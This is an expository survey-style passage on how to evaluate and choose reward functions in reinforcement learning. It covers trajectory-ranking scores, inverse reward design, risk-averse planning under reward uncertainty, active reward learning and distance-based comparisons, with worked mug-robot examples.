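People who can't write down a reward can often say which of two robot runs they prefer. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned such judgements into a score for rewards, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). A person ranks some trajectories, the candidate reward ranks the same trajectories by their returns, and the score measures how well the two rankings agree:

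TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ counts the pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ counts those tied only in the person's ranking. The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. The formula is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings.

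Suppose a person ranks four runs of the mug robot, and two candidate rewards give them the following returns.

| Trajectory | Person's rank | Return, candidate 1 | Return, candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug in rack, direct route | 1 | 7.3 | 10 |
| Mug in rack, after a detour | 2 | 5.9 | 10 |
| Mug on counter | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mug on floor | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Four trajectories make six pairs. Candidate 1 orders five of them as the person does and reverses the counter and the floor, so its TAC is (5 − 1) / √(6 × 6), or about 0.67. Candidate 2 orders four pairs as the person does and ties the other two, so its TAC is 4 / √(6 × 4), or about 0.82. Choosing the candidate with the highest TAC is the same as applying the selection rule with the person's ranking as the reference and (1 − TAC)/2 as the distance. Here it picks candidate 2, which ranks the counter and the floor equally, over candidate 1,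 which ranks the floor higher.

Episode return correlation also compares the returns of whole trajectories, but it needs numerical returns from a second reward function, whereas TAC needs only a ranking of the trajectories.

People can also rank gambles between trajectories, which tests the sizes of rewards as well as their order. In Muslimani and colleagues' example, a reward gives a return of 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. This matches the obvious human ranking, so the TAC over these three is 1. A fourth option is a car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked, which lowers the TAC to 0.67. The reward would match that preference only if the return for a crash were below −90.

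### When equivalent rewards get the same score

Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it leaves its TAC unchanged. Potential shaping also leaves it unchanged if the two trajectories in each pair start in the same state or, when the pair consists of gambles, if both gambles have the same distribution of starting states. Muslimani and colleagues proved that if the starting distributions differ, some potential will reverse the order of the pair.

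The proofs assume trajectories that never end, but people judge short clips. Take the earlier potential of 5 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, with γ at 0.9. A three-step clip that starts in the living room and ends in the kitchen gains 0.9³ × 5, or about 3.6, from shaping, while one that starts and ends in the living room gains nothing. This can change how the reward ranks the clips, so two equivalent rewards may get different scores. Adding a positive constant to the reward at every step can also change the ranking when the clips differ in length, because it favours the longer one.

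### Do practitioners choose better with the score?

Muslimani and colleagues tested TAC with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners on Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world in which an agent has to avoid hunger but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants studied an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips, and then chose between pairs of reward functions, making four choices in each of three conditions. A choice was correct if policies trained on the chosen reward did better than those trained on the other.

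| Information shown | Correct choices | Reported workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Reward functions and TAC | 93% | 1.96 |
| Reward functions, TAC and a plot comparing the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

The improvements in accuracy and workload were statistically significant. Participants also took about half as long with TAC alone as with no score, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The measured times also excluded the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories. Three participants made no mistakes even without the score.

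The "expert" ranking came from a formula that ordered the trajectories by the number of steps the agent spent without hunger. The researchers used the same measure to decide which reward was better. The study therefore shows that practitioners can make good use of a correct ranking, but it does not show that people would have produced one.

Most of the choices were also between a usable reward and a nearly useless one. In 11 of the 12 pairs, policies trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than two steps without hunger in a 200-step episode, while those trained on the better reward averaged 30 to 52. As with EPIC in PointMaze, the evidence is strongest for rejecting bad candidate rewards.

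A follow-up paper, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), gave another 11 practitioners a harder job, which was to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. This time the preferences came from a human, one of the researchers, who compared 148 pairs of clips. All participants could see the returns their current weights gave to each clip, and six also saw the TAC.

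Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the target pad in 63% of trials for the group with TAC and 20% for the group without it. The difference was statistically significant, and the group with TAC reported a workload about 30% lower. But the groups were tiny, with only five people in the group without TAC. That group's standard error was also 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one person's reward succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never did. Participants still needed a lot of trial and error, changing the weights 44 times on average with TAC and 50 times without it.

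### How many trajectories a ranking needs

To see whether 12 trajectories were enough, Muslimani and colleagues computed the TAC of 54 reward functions on samples of different sizes and compared the results with scores from 1,200 trajectories. The rank correlation was 0.83 for samples of 12, 0.93 for 25 and 0.98 for 100. If we ignore ties, a correlation of 0.83 means that about 9% of the pairs of rewards were ranked in the opposite order, compared with about 3.5% for samples of 25.

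These figures come from one small grid world and a noise-free ranking. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) reports that, in a racing game, TAC reliably predicted which rewards would produce preferred agents only when the set of preferences was large enough. The project had 400 preferences for this test, but its main experiments collected only 10 per round for at most four rounds, fewer than the 66 pairs in a full ranking of 12 trajectories. TAC therefore probably did little to help choose rewards in those experiments.

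The same paper notes that nobody had proved that a reward with a higher TAC leads to agents people prefer. EPIC and STARC have theorems linking distance to regret, even if the bounds are loose, while the evidence for TAC is experimental.

### Rankings that come from a known reward

Much of the 2026 work that uses TAC computes it against a known reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a method for cases where running policies is too slow or dangerous. Language models first propose a few measurable features, such as the share of a population in critical condition and the strictness of a lockdown. EARS then makes up trajectories by picking random totals for each feature, collects judgements about which of two trajectories is better, and fits weights to those judgements.

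Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues evaluated the learned reward by ranking 500 simulated trajectories with it and with the known reward, then computing the TAC between the two rankings. In one insulin-dosing task, EARS scored 0.85 when a language model answered the questions from a realistic written description of the goals. A reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description scored 0.27. But EARS did worse than direct writing on one of the two traffic-control rewards.

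Training policies in these simulators takes a lot of computation, so the team used TAC instead and did not check what the learned rewards would make an agent do. The 500 trajectories came from policies at various stages of training on the known reward, and a policy trained on the learned one might behave quite differently. The paper leaves to future work whether people can sensibly judge made-up trajectories, some of them physically impossible.

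Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) also used TAC to compare learned rewards with a known reward in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. Their method, R4, learns a reward from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" by training the predicted returns to follow the same order as the ratings. The known reward was the environment's own, which had also generated the simulated ratings. R4 generally came closer to it than the other methods did.

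A separate test collected ratings from eight people and evaluated the learned rewards by training policies with them. In Hopper, the one-legged robot task, rewards learned with R4 led to an average return of 1,410, compared with 724 for an earlier rating method. The participants used from 4 to 12 rating levels and often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns under the environment's reward. They may have been inconsistent, or they may have cared about things that reward leaves out. A TAC computed against the environment's reward would count both as errors.

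TAC can also become the training objective. The coefficient itself is no use for gradient-based training, because it changes only when two trajectories swap places. Muslimani and colleagues therefore introduced a smooth version in 2026, Soft-TAC, which minimises

1 − average of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

Here G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories under the learned reward, y is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if the second, and α sets how sharply the function switches between the two. Rewards trained with this function on the 148 Lunar Lander preferences led to successful landings in 70% of trials, compared with 50% for rewards trained with the usual formula. The difference was not significant, and the game's own reward led to successful landings in 100% of trials.

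Soft-TAC did better in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where it cut the average lap time from 277.7 seconds with the usual formula to 270.7. But the preferences came from lap times, so the reference was again a known measure. And as with the EPIC distance of REDS, a high TAC on the pairs used in training isn't independent evidence of a good reward.

### A short test for misalignment

Sometimes engineers only need to know whether a reward is acceptable. In *Value Alignment Verification* (2021), Brown and colleagues looked for a short set of questions that would expose a misaligned agent.

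A simple case shows how a few questions can be enough. Suppose we know that a robot's reward is the number of mugs it delivers minus p times the number of lamps it breaks, but we don't know p. Its owner would accept a broken lamp for 50 extra mugs but not for 20. We ask the robot about both trades. If it refuses to break a lamp for 20 extra mugs but agrees for 50, p must be between 20 and 50, and we can predict its answer to any trade outside that range. If no trade inside that range ever comes up, the robot will always choose as its owner would.

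The test is short because we assume that we know the right answers, that only mugs and lamps count, that the reward adds them up, and that the robot answers according to the reward it acts on. If the reward also gave points for smashing vases, the robot would still pass.

Muslimani and colleagues point out that Brown and colleagues' method requires the true reward, so the objection that opened this section applies to it too. The method also gives only a pass or a fail, and it defines alignment by optimal policies. If two candidates both fail, it doesn't show which is closer to acceptable. It would be more useful as a final check on a candidate that engineers have chosen by another method.

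### Choosing among rewards written by language models

When a language model writes the candidate rewards, the reference can be a measure of task success. Eureka scores the policy trained on each reward with a metric that the user supplies, such as average forward speed for a running robot. It then prompts the language model to improve the best reward. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, object that Eureka therefore relies on the user to define good performance.

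Their system, LEARN-Opt, also writes the metrics. It starts from a plain-language description of the robot and the task, and works in rounds:

1. A language model writes eight candidate rewards, and the system trains a policy on each in a simulator.
2. A language model proposes a way to measure success and writes a program that ranks the policies by it. The system does this three times, to produce three separate judges.
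3. Each judge votes for a candidate, and the majority wins.
4. The language model writes variations on the winner for the next round. The judges stay the same.

The reference is now the language model's interpretation of the task description. Using three judges gives some protection against a badly chosen metric, but all three come from the same model and description. If the model interprets "open the cabinet door" as pulling hard on the handle, it could make that mistake in all three metrics and in the candidate rewards.

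Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five simulated control tasks. The best LEARN-Opt reward beat the simulator's default reward on three tasks. On the cabinet-opening task, it also did far better than the best Eureka reward. Eureka was slightly ahead on the quadcopter and humanoid tasks, though mostly within the margin of error.

However, the average run of either system did worse than the default reward on every task, and the researchers used hand-written metrics to identify the best of the ten runs. A user without such a metric would have no equally reliable way to pick that run. LEARN-Opt doesn't use a human metric within each run, but its reported success still depends on one to choose among the runs.

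### What the judges don't see

The main objection to human judgements is that they cover only the trajectories people were shown. The grid-world reward that gave 1 whenever no goal was visible matched the true reward closely on the original grid, so a ranking of trajectories from that grid would probably have given it a TAC close to 1. The ranking could expose the error only if it included a trajectory in which the goal disappeared for some other reason. Muslimani and colleagues recommend showing people qualitatively different behaviours, and used partly trained agents to generate theirs. Saliency maps and altered inputs could help identify further cases to include.

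A larger sample doesn't solve the problem on its own, because TAC gives every pair equal weight while training steers the robot towards whatever the reward ranks highest. Suppose a candidate ranks 500 trajectories correctly except that it puts the worst one first. It gets only 499 of 124,750 pairs wrong, so its TAC is 0.992, yet a robot trained on it may learn to produce the worst trajectory in the set. With 12 trajectories, the same mistake would reduce the TAC to 0.67.

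People may also see only part of each trajectory. In the Hopper study by Kharyal and colleagues, episodes could last 1,000 steps, but the clips showed only the first 200. The researchers had found 50 steps too short to judge the behaviour, and longer clips tend to make reward learning harder. Someone who sees only these clips can't penalise a fall at step 300. If the TAC uses the same clips, it gives the same score to two rewards that differ only in how they treat later falls.

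A limited view can even make the true reward score lower than another candidate. Suppose the mug robot drops a mug behind the rack, where it looks neatly put away on camera. A person ranks four clips from best to worst: a quick delivery, the hidden drop, a slow delivery, and a mug left on the counter. The true reward puts the hidden drop last, which reverses two of the six pairs and gives a TAC of 0.33. A candidate that rewards only how the scene looks on camera can match the person's ranking exactly and score 1, so the selection rule would choose it over the true reward.

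## The case for planning under uncertainty about the reward

A human ranking can be as unreliable as a stand-in reference, and engineers may be unable to tell which of their sources is wrong. Some researchers therefore advise against committing to any single reward. They treat a learned or written reward as evidence about the true reward, assign a probability to each reward that might be the true one, and choose behaviour that does well across all of them.

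### A choice with unequal stakes

Suppose the mug robot can stack the mugs and carry them in one trip, carry them one at a time, or leave them on the table. Stacking leaves faint scratches. The engineers think the owner probably doesn't mind scratches, but they aren't sure.

| True reward | Probability | Stack | One at a time | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant (owner doesn't mind scratches) | 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
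| Strict (owner hates scratches) | 0.2 | −10 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | −0.4 | 1 | 0 |

If the engineers take the more likely reward as their reference, the nearest candidate will rank stacking first. But stacking is worth −0.4 on average, while carrying the mugs one at a time is worth 1 whatever the owner thinks. Stacking would have the higher expected reward only if the probability of the tolerant reward were above 11/12, or about 0.92.

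Averaging the distance over both possible rewards doesn't help. The Pearson distance depends only on the correlation between two rewards, computed here with the three outcomes weighted equally. The tolerant reward is at distance 0 from itself and 0.955 from the strict reward, so its average distance is 0.2 × 0.955, or about 0.19. The average reward in the last row leads to the right choice, but it is at distance 0.799 from the tolerant reward and 0.335 from the strict one, for an average of about 0.71. The selection rule would therefore pick the tolerant reward by a wide margin.

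The distance leads to the wrong choice because it ignores the scale of the reward. If we divide the strict reward by ten, its distance from any given candidate stays the same. But stacking is then worth 1.4 on average and carrying the mugs one at a time only 0.82, so stacking becomes the right choice. A rule based only on the probabilities and these distances would make the same choice in both cases.

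A defender of distances could weight each distance by the standard deviation of the possible true reward's values. The tolerant reward then scores 0.95 and the average reward 0.86, which reverses the choice. This fix requires the two rewards to share a scale, and learned rewards often don't.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) applied this approach to rewards that people write by hand. In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target across dirt and grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and the robot drives into some in a new place. Her reward worked in the places she had in mind. The researchers argue that the robot should treat her reward as an observation about what she wants, valid in the environment she wrote it for.

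Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. Let the true reward be a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares the robot crosses, and call the list of weights w. Let φ be the average feature counts of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. Then

P(written reward | w) = exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

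Here β describes how reliably the designer picks a good reward. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bayes' rule turns this round:

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, the probability of each set of weights before anyone sees the written reward. The result is the posterior, the probability afterwards.

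For example, suppose a robot in training can reach the target by crossing six squares of dirt or three squares of grass. The true reward is −1 for each dirt square and either −1 or −4 for each grass square, with equal prior probability. Alice can write a reward function that leads the robot over the dirt or one that leads it over the grass, and she chooses dirt. The dirt route has a true value of −6, and the grass route has a true value of −3 if the grass reward is −1 and −12 if it is −4. With β at 1, the probability that Alice would write the dirt reward function is 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.05, if the grass reward is −1, and about 0.998 if it is −4. The posterior probability that the grass reward is −4 is therefore about 95%.

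Alice's reward gives no information about lava because the training environment has none. The lava count is zero whatever reward she writes, so the weight on lava drops out of the formula. The posterior for that weight is therefore the same as the prior, even if her reward sets the weight to zero.

The robot still needs a rule for acting on the posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that maximising expected reward is the same as planning with the average reward, which ignores the uncertainty. If lava is as likely to be good as bad under the prior, its average weight is zero and the robot drives through it. They instead drew sample weights from the posterior and chose the route with the highest worst-case reward across the samples. Taking the worst case separately at each step proved more robust than taking it over the whole route, probably because the whole-route version relies on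 a single sample assigning low reward to every kind of risky terrain at once.

They tested this in 2017 on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. A robot that combined the inference with worst-case planning entered the lava substantially less often than one that followed the written reward literally. In another version, two sensors agreed during training, but in the test one classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. The same robot handled this by going to the target that both sensors identified.

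In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. With this method, the robot still avoided lava when the written reward was a linear function of those numbers. All methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

### Posteriors from demonstrations

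Computing Z(w) requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. As a shortcut, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated the behaviour from training as a set of expert demonstrations. This connects their method to Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a posterior over rewards from real demonstrations.

The usual model assumes that a demonstrator in state s picks action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ). Q(s, a) is the return from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards, and a larger τ means the demonstrator makes more mistakes. If there are two actions, one has a Q-value 2 higher than the other, and τ is 1, the demonstrator picks the better one about 88% of the time. A reward under which most of the demonstrated actions are good therefore stays plausible even if an occasional action is not.

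Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, used such a posterior to set the level of caution. Their method, BROIL, finds the policy that maximises

λ × average return + (1 − λ) × CVaR

The average is over the posterior. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over only the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Lowering λ from 1 to 0 shifts the objective from the average return alone to CVaR alone.

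CVaR takes probability into account, unlike a pure worst case. With a 20% chance of the strict reward, the worst 5% of cases for stacking are all worth −10, so a planner using either measure would not stack. If that chance falls to 0.1%, a worst-case planner still would not stack. But only a fiftieth of the worst 5% is now worth −10 and the rest is worth 2, so the CVaR of stacking is 1.76, above the 1 for carrying the mugs one at a time.

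In one of Brown and colleagues' two case studies, a factory had to decide when to replace ageing machine parts. The cost of doing nothing was low on average but could be very high for old machines. The policy never replaced anything with λ at 1, but with λ at 0 it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Policies with λ between 0 and 1 gave up a little average return for a large improvement in the worst cases.

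The other study used a single demonstration on a grid with white and red squares. The demonstrator stayed on white, which left open how bad red was. BROIL with λ at 1 took a shortcut across red. Another version of BROIL judged each policy by its return relative to the demonstrator's, and with λ at 0 it avoided red completely. Both versions had better average returns and better worst cases than two earlier methods, one that ignored risk and one that planned for an adversary. But Brown and colleagues computed these returns over the same posterior that BROIL had used for planning, so the comparison shows that BROIL makes good use of a posterior but doesn't test whether the posterior was right.

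The main practical obstacle has been computing a posterior for realistic tasks, because the standard procedure solves a planning problem for each reward it considers. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) avoided this by using people's preferences between demonstrations. Its method sampled tens of thousands of rewards in minutes on a laptop and achieved the best results at the time on three of five Atari games. Scaling is still a research problem, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents its method as a step towards higher-dimensional tasks.

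### Combining several candidates

A team with several candidate rewards can use all of them as evidence about the true reward. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, which is easier than writing one that works in all of them. The method assumes each written reward depends only on the true reward and its own environment, so it can multiply the probabilities from the inverse reward design formula to get one posterior over the true reward.

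This multiplication can fail when the sources conflict. Suppose one method gives a 99% probability that Alice wants cake and 1% that she wants pasta, while another gives 99% to avocado toast and 1% to pasta. Each gives zero probability to the other's most likely option. With an even prior, multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them gives pasta 100%, although both methods gave it only 1%.

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, argue that when two methods assign high probability to conflicting rewards, at least one method must be wrong, so the robot should fall back on a broader distribution over rewards. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes behaviour generated from the two rewards in varying proportions and finds a reward that would explain each mixture. They prove that following any reward in the resulting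 distribution gives at least as much expected true reward as following the worse of the two original rewards. This guarantee is weak, since picking one of the two at random also satisfies it.

They also found that a broader distribution offers more protection but less guidance. In a simulated kitchen, one reward gave 3 for cake, the other gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. Cake and toast need dough, and making dough uses up the flour that pasta needs. Under MIRD the robot made dough, because either original reward would lead to cake or toast, and then stopped. A variant, MIRD-IF, assumes that each reward may be wrong about any single item. It therefore allows for cake and toast both being worthless, so the robot kept the flour. Which behaviour is better depends on how the rewards went wrong, which can't be determined from the rewards alone.

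### Asking instead of choosing

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the key use of their posterior to be asking the designer follow-up questions. In the mug example, the robot could ask the owner about scratches. It would then stack the mugs if the owner didn't mind and carry them one at a time otherwise, for an average reward of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. Without asking, the best it can do is 1. Asking whether to leave the mugs on the table would gain nothing, since carrying them one at a time is better than leaving them under both rewards.

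In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) turned this into a general rule for choosing questions. In their example, a robot has time for only four moves to collect food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. Two routes might be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method that tried to learn the whole reward would ask about all four foods.

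Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) repeats these steps:

1. Draw several rewards from the posterior and find a good policy for each.
2. Pick the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question whose answer should give the most information about that difference.
4. Update the posterior with the answer.

At the end, it trains a policy on the average reward.

The clearest results come from two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated short clips of behaviour. The table shows the regret of the final policies after 20 questions.

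| How the method chose questions | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| To learn most about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, with the set of policies updated only once | 7.6 | 12 |

Lindner and colleagues also measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones. They found that IDRL's reward was not necessarily more accurate overall, but was accurate where the choice between policies depended on it. Measuring distance to the true reward over the whole corridor might therefore have missed most of IDRL's advantage.

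IDRL's advantage was smaller elsewhere. In a driving simulator, it did only slightly better than asking the questions that revealed most about the reward. On eight standard movement tasks with 1,400 comparisons each, it learned faster on average but did worse than asking random questions on a few of them. It also takes much longer to run, about 40 hours on the corridor tasks compared with two or three for the simpler methods. All the answers came from a program that knew the true reward, so the results don't show how IDRL handles human mistakes. Lindner and colleagues add that a reward learned this way for one environment may not generalise well to others.

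A robot can also ask for help before it reaches a new environment. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that looks for environments where the current reward probably needs revision and shows them to the designer. For example, it might show Alice a map with lava before her robot encounters any.

### When no hypothesis is right

All these methods can fail if the true reward isn't among their candidate rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method won't work well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

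*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot's arm down because they want it to keep cups close to the table. The robot has no feature for distance to the table, so it interprets the push as evidence about something else, such as distance from the person. More pushes would make it more confident in a wrong answer. Keeping track of uncertainty doesn't prevent this, because Bayes' rule compares the robot's hypotheses only with each other.

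Bobu and colleagues solve this by having the robot infer how well any hypothesis explains what the person does. Robots usually assume a fixed degree of human error, like the τ above, but here the robot treats that degree as another unknown. If the pushes look nearly random under every hypothesis, the robot infers that its hypotheses explain them badly and that it should give the pushes little weight.

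This check can miss problems. Bobu and colleagues note that a robot may explain a human input fairly well with the wrong hypothesis and attribute the rest to noise. This becomes easier as the robot has more hypotheses, and only a lot of varied human input can then reveal the mismatch. They tested the method on motion planning with few features, where a mismatch is relatively easy to notice.

### The prior as a hidden reference

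A robot that has never seen lava relies entirely on its prior to decide whether to cross it. Critics can therefore say that the prior serves the same purpose as a reference reward, though less visibly.

An even prior isn't neutral either, even though it is meant to express ignorance. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that a common choice, treating all reward values between −1 and 1 as equally likely, favours some policies over others. Suppose a robot can take a mug left to a cupboard or right to the kitchen, where the mug can go on the rack or the counter. If the three places get independent values from this prior, the cupboard has the highest value a third of the time, so before any demonstration the probability that the best policy goes right is two thirds.

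Extending the prior to all possible rewards doesn't work, because an unlimited range of rewards fits the demonstrations and the averages become infinite. Engineers therefore have to set bounds on the rewards, which is another assumption. Lazzati and Metelli propose priors that make every policy equally likely. They also derive a formula for the average of the rewards that fit the demonstrations, so the robot can still plan with a single reward.

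Defenders of planning under uncertainty can reply that a fixed reference reward is also a prior, with probability 1 on a single reward. Unlike a broader prior, it stays the same however much data arrives. Engineers can also repeat the calculation with several priors and, if the robot's choice changes, identify a question to ask.

### The cost of caution

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also miss things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid a pot of gold if it had never seen one. Brown and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that never merges onto a busy highway.

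One response is to be cautious only where the posterior is uncertain. A later version of BROIL, in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), can imitate the demonstrator where a feature's value is unclear and try to outperform the demonstrator where it is well established.

Researchers who train language models face the same choice, because they often score answers with several reward models that disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three common ways to combine the scores follow from one formula:

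cautious reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

Here r is the uncertain reward and β sets the degree of caution, with a smaller β meaning more caution. For stacking the mugs, the formula gives −0.52 when β is 100, −1.8 when it is 10 and −8.4 when it is 1. The result approaches the average of −0.4 as β grows and the worst case of −10 as β shrinks. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula equals the average minus the variance divided by 2β.

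The stacking values don't follow a bell curve, and with β at 1 this variance rule gives −11.9, which is worse than the strict reward. Hahami and colleagues warn that this can happen when β is small. They also calculate that a variance estimated from five reward models has a typical error of about 71%. A penalty for disagreement also won't catch errors that the models share.

Diverse behaviour may be more robust than caution when the reward is uncertain. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy to spread its actions over the best choices under different plausible rewards, and reports that this policy handled noisy rewards better than cautious combinations of several models did.

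### A common scale

A reward's scale matters when engineers average that reward with others, though it is harmless when the reward is used alone. In the mug example, the scale of the strict reward determined whether the robot should stack. If the two rewards came from different learning methods, that scale could be an accident of training.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) discusses a possible solution from philosophy, rescaling each set of values to have the same variance across the available options. If we do this to the mug rewards, the robot stacks. The rescaling removes the information that a scratched mug would be a disaster for a strict owner, as the Pearson distance did. Removing it is right if the −10 came from an arbitrary scale, but wrong if the −10 reflects what the owner cares about.

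Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead use MIRD, which mixes the behaviours that the rewards produce. The sizes of the rewards then matter less, but they also can't be used as a sign of high stakes. When the researchers combined a reward of 1 for toast with a reward of between 0.01 and 0.7 for cake, the larger reward overwhelmed the smaller one least often under MIRD and MIRD-IF.

Worst-case planning also needs a common zero point. Subtracting 20 from every value in the tolerant reward leaves the differences between the options unchanged, but the values become −18, −19 and −20. The worst cases over both rewards are then −18 for stacking, −19 for carrying the mugs one at a time and −20 for leaving them, so the robot stacks. Carrying them one at a time would still have the highest average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measured each reward relative to a baseline, and the baseline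 that worked best in their tests was behaviour typical of the training environment.

In the mug example, the engineers can set the zero and the unit by assuming that leaving the mugs is worth 0 and carrying them one at a time is worth 1, whatever the owner thinks of scratches. The strict reward of −10 then means that the owner would be indifferent between leaving the mugs and a gamble with a 1 in 11 chance of stacking them and a 10 in 11 chance of carrying them one at a time. The engineers could ask the owner about such gambles.

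## Does the nearest candidate lead to the best behaviour when the reference is right?

Even when the engineers have the true reward and use it as the reference, the nearest candidate can lead to worse behaviour than one further away. The comparison may leave out the steps on which a candidate is wrong. Training may fail to find a good policy for a candidate that is right, or it may optimise the robot's behaviour so strongly that small errors in a candidate start to matter.

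### Large errors on rare steps

The selection rule fails most clearly on Mirage, a reward that Gleave and colleagues designed in 2020 to be higher near a false goal in PointMaze than at the real one. With random coverage, Mirage had an EPIC distance of 0.017 and the regression reward had one of 0.036, so the rule would have chosen Mirage over the regression reward. But policies trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4 in the training maze, compared with −5.47 for those trained on the regression reward.

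The false goal is far from the agent's start and on the other side of the wall, so a random policy rarely gets there. An expert policy is even less likely to visit it, because it isn't near the best route. Mirage's distance was only 0.00005 with expert steps.

An example shows why a candidate at a small distance from the reference can still lead to a large loss. A robot's true reward is 1 for every step that ends in the kitchen and 0 for any other step, and half of the steps in the coverage distribution end in the kitchen. A candidate matches the true reward everywhere except on the balcony, where it gives 2 instead of 0. A robot trained on the candidate goes to the balcony and stays there, where it earns no true reward. The table shows how the distance depends on the share of steps in the coverage distribution that end on the balcony.

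| Share of steps ending on the balcony | Average error | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 0.002 |

The robot behaves equally badly in all three cases. If p is the share of steps spent on the balcony and h is the size of the error there, the distance is roughly h√p. The balcony attracts the robot permanently only if h is more than 1, so a candidate whose only error is this one is harmless if its distance is below about √p. If one step in 10,000 is on the balcony, that threshold is about 0.01.

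This doesn't contradict the EPIC regret bound. The bound includes the factor K, which must be at least 1/p here because the robot ends up spending all its time on the balcony. As p shrinks, the distance falls in proportion to √p but K grows in proportion to 1/p, so the bound gets weaker as the candidate gets nearer. If the coverage distribution is fixed and includes every possible step, a small enough distance guarantees low regret, but how small depends on the rarest step that could attract the robot.

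### Does broader coverage solve this?

Gleave and colleagues reply that engineers should choose coverage more carefully. They switched between the expert and random policies at intervals. The expert actions often took the agent around the wall, and the random ones made it stray from the route to the goal. Mirage's distance rose to 0.397, while the regression reward's was 0.026, so choosing the nearest candidate would have worked well.

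But this was the only one of seven coverage distributions that exposed Mirage. With the other six, Mirage was nearer to the true reward than all four learned rewards were. One of the six had very broad coverage because it drew states and next states independently from a bell curve. Gleave and colleagues point out that such distributions put much of their probability on impossible jumps. So broad coverage isn't enough, and it has to include places that a trained robot could reach.

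The mixture also relied on an expert that the researchers had trained on the true reward. Needing to train a policy for good coverage removes some of the advantage of using distances, although one expert can serve for all the candidates. Human demonstrations might provide the same coverage.

Gleave and colleagues correctly add that any method that treats the reward as a black box, including the rollout method, can judge only the steps it visits. But the steps a rollout visits depend on training, which searches for the steps that the candidate rewards most. In PointMaze, this search led policies trained on Mirage away from the true goal. If engineers can evaluate the reference anywhere, they can do a similar search without training a policy, by finding the states to which each candidate gives its highest rewards and adding them to the comparison. For Mirage, the search should lead to the false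 goal.

With random steps, the 95% interval for Mirage's distance was wide, from 0.003 to 0.035, while the intervals for the four learned rewards were within 1% of their averages. Mirage's estimate probably depended on whether the sample included a visit to the false goal. The wide interval would have given an engineer reason to collect more steps, but even its upper end was below the regression reward's distance.

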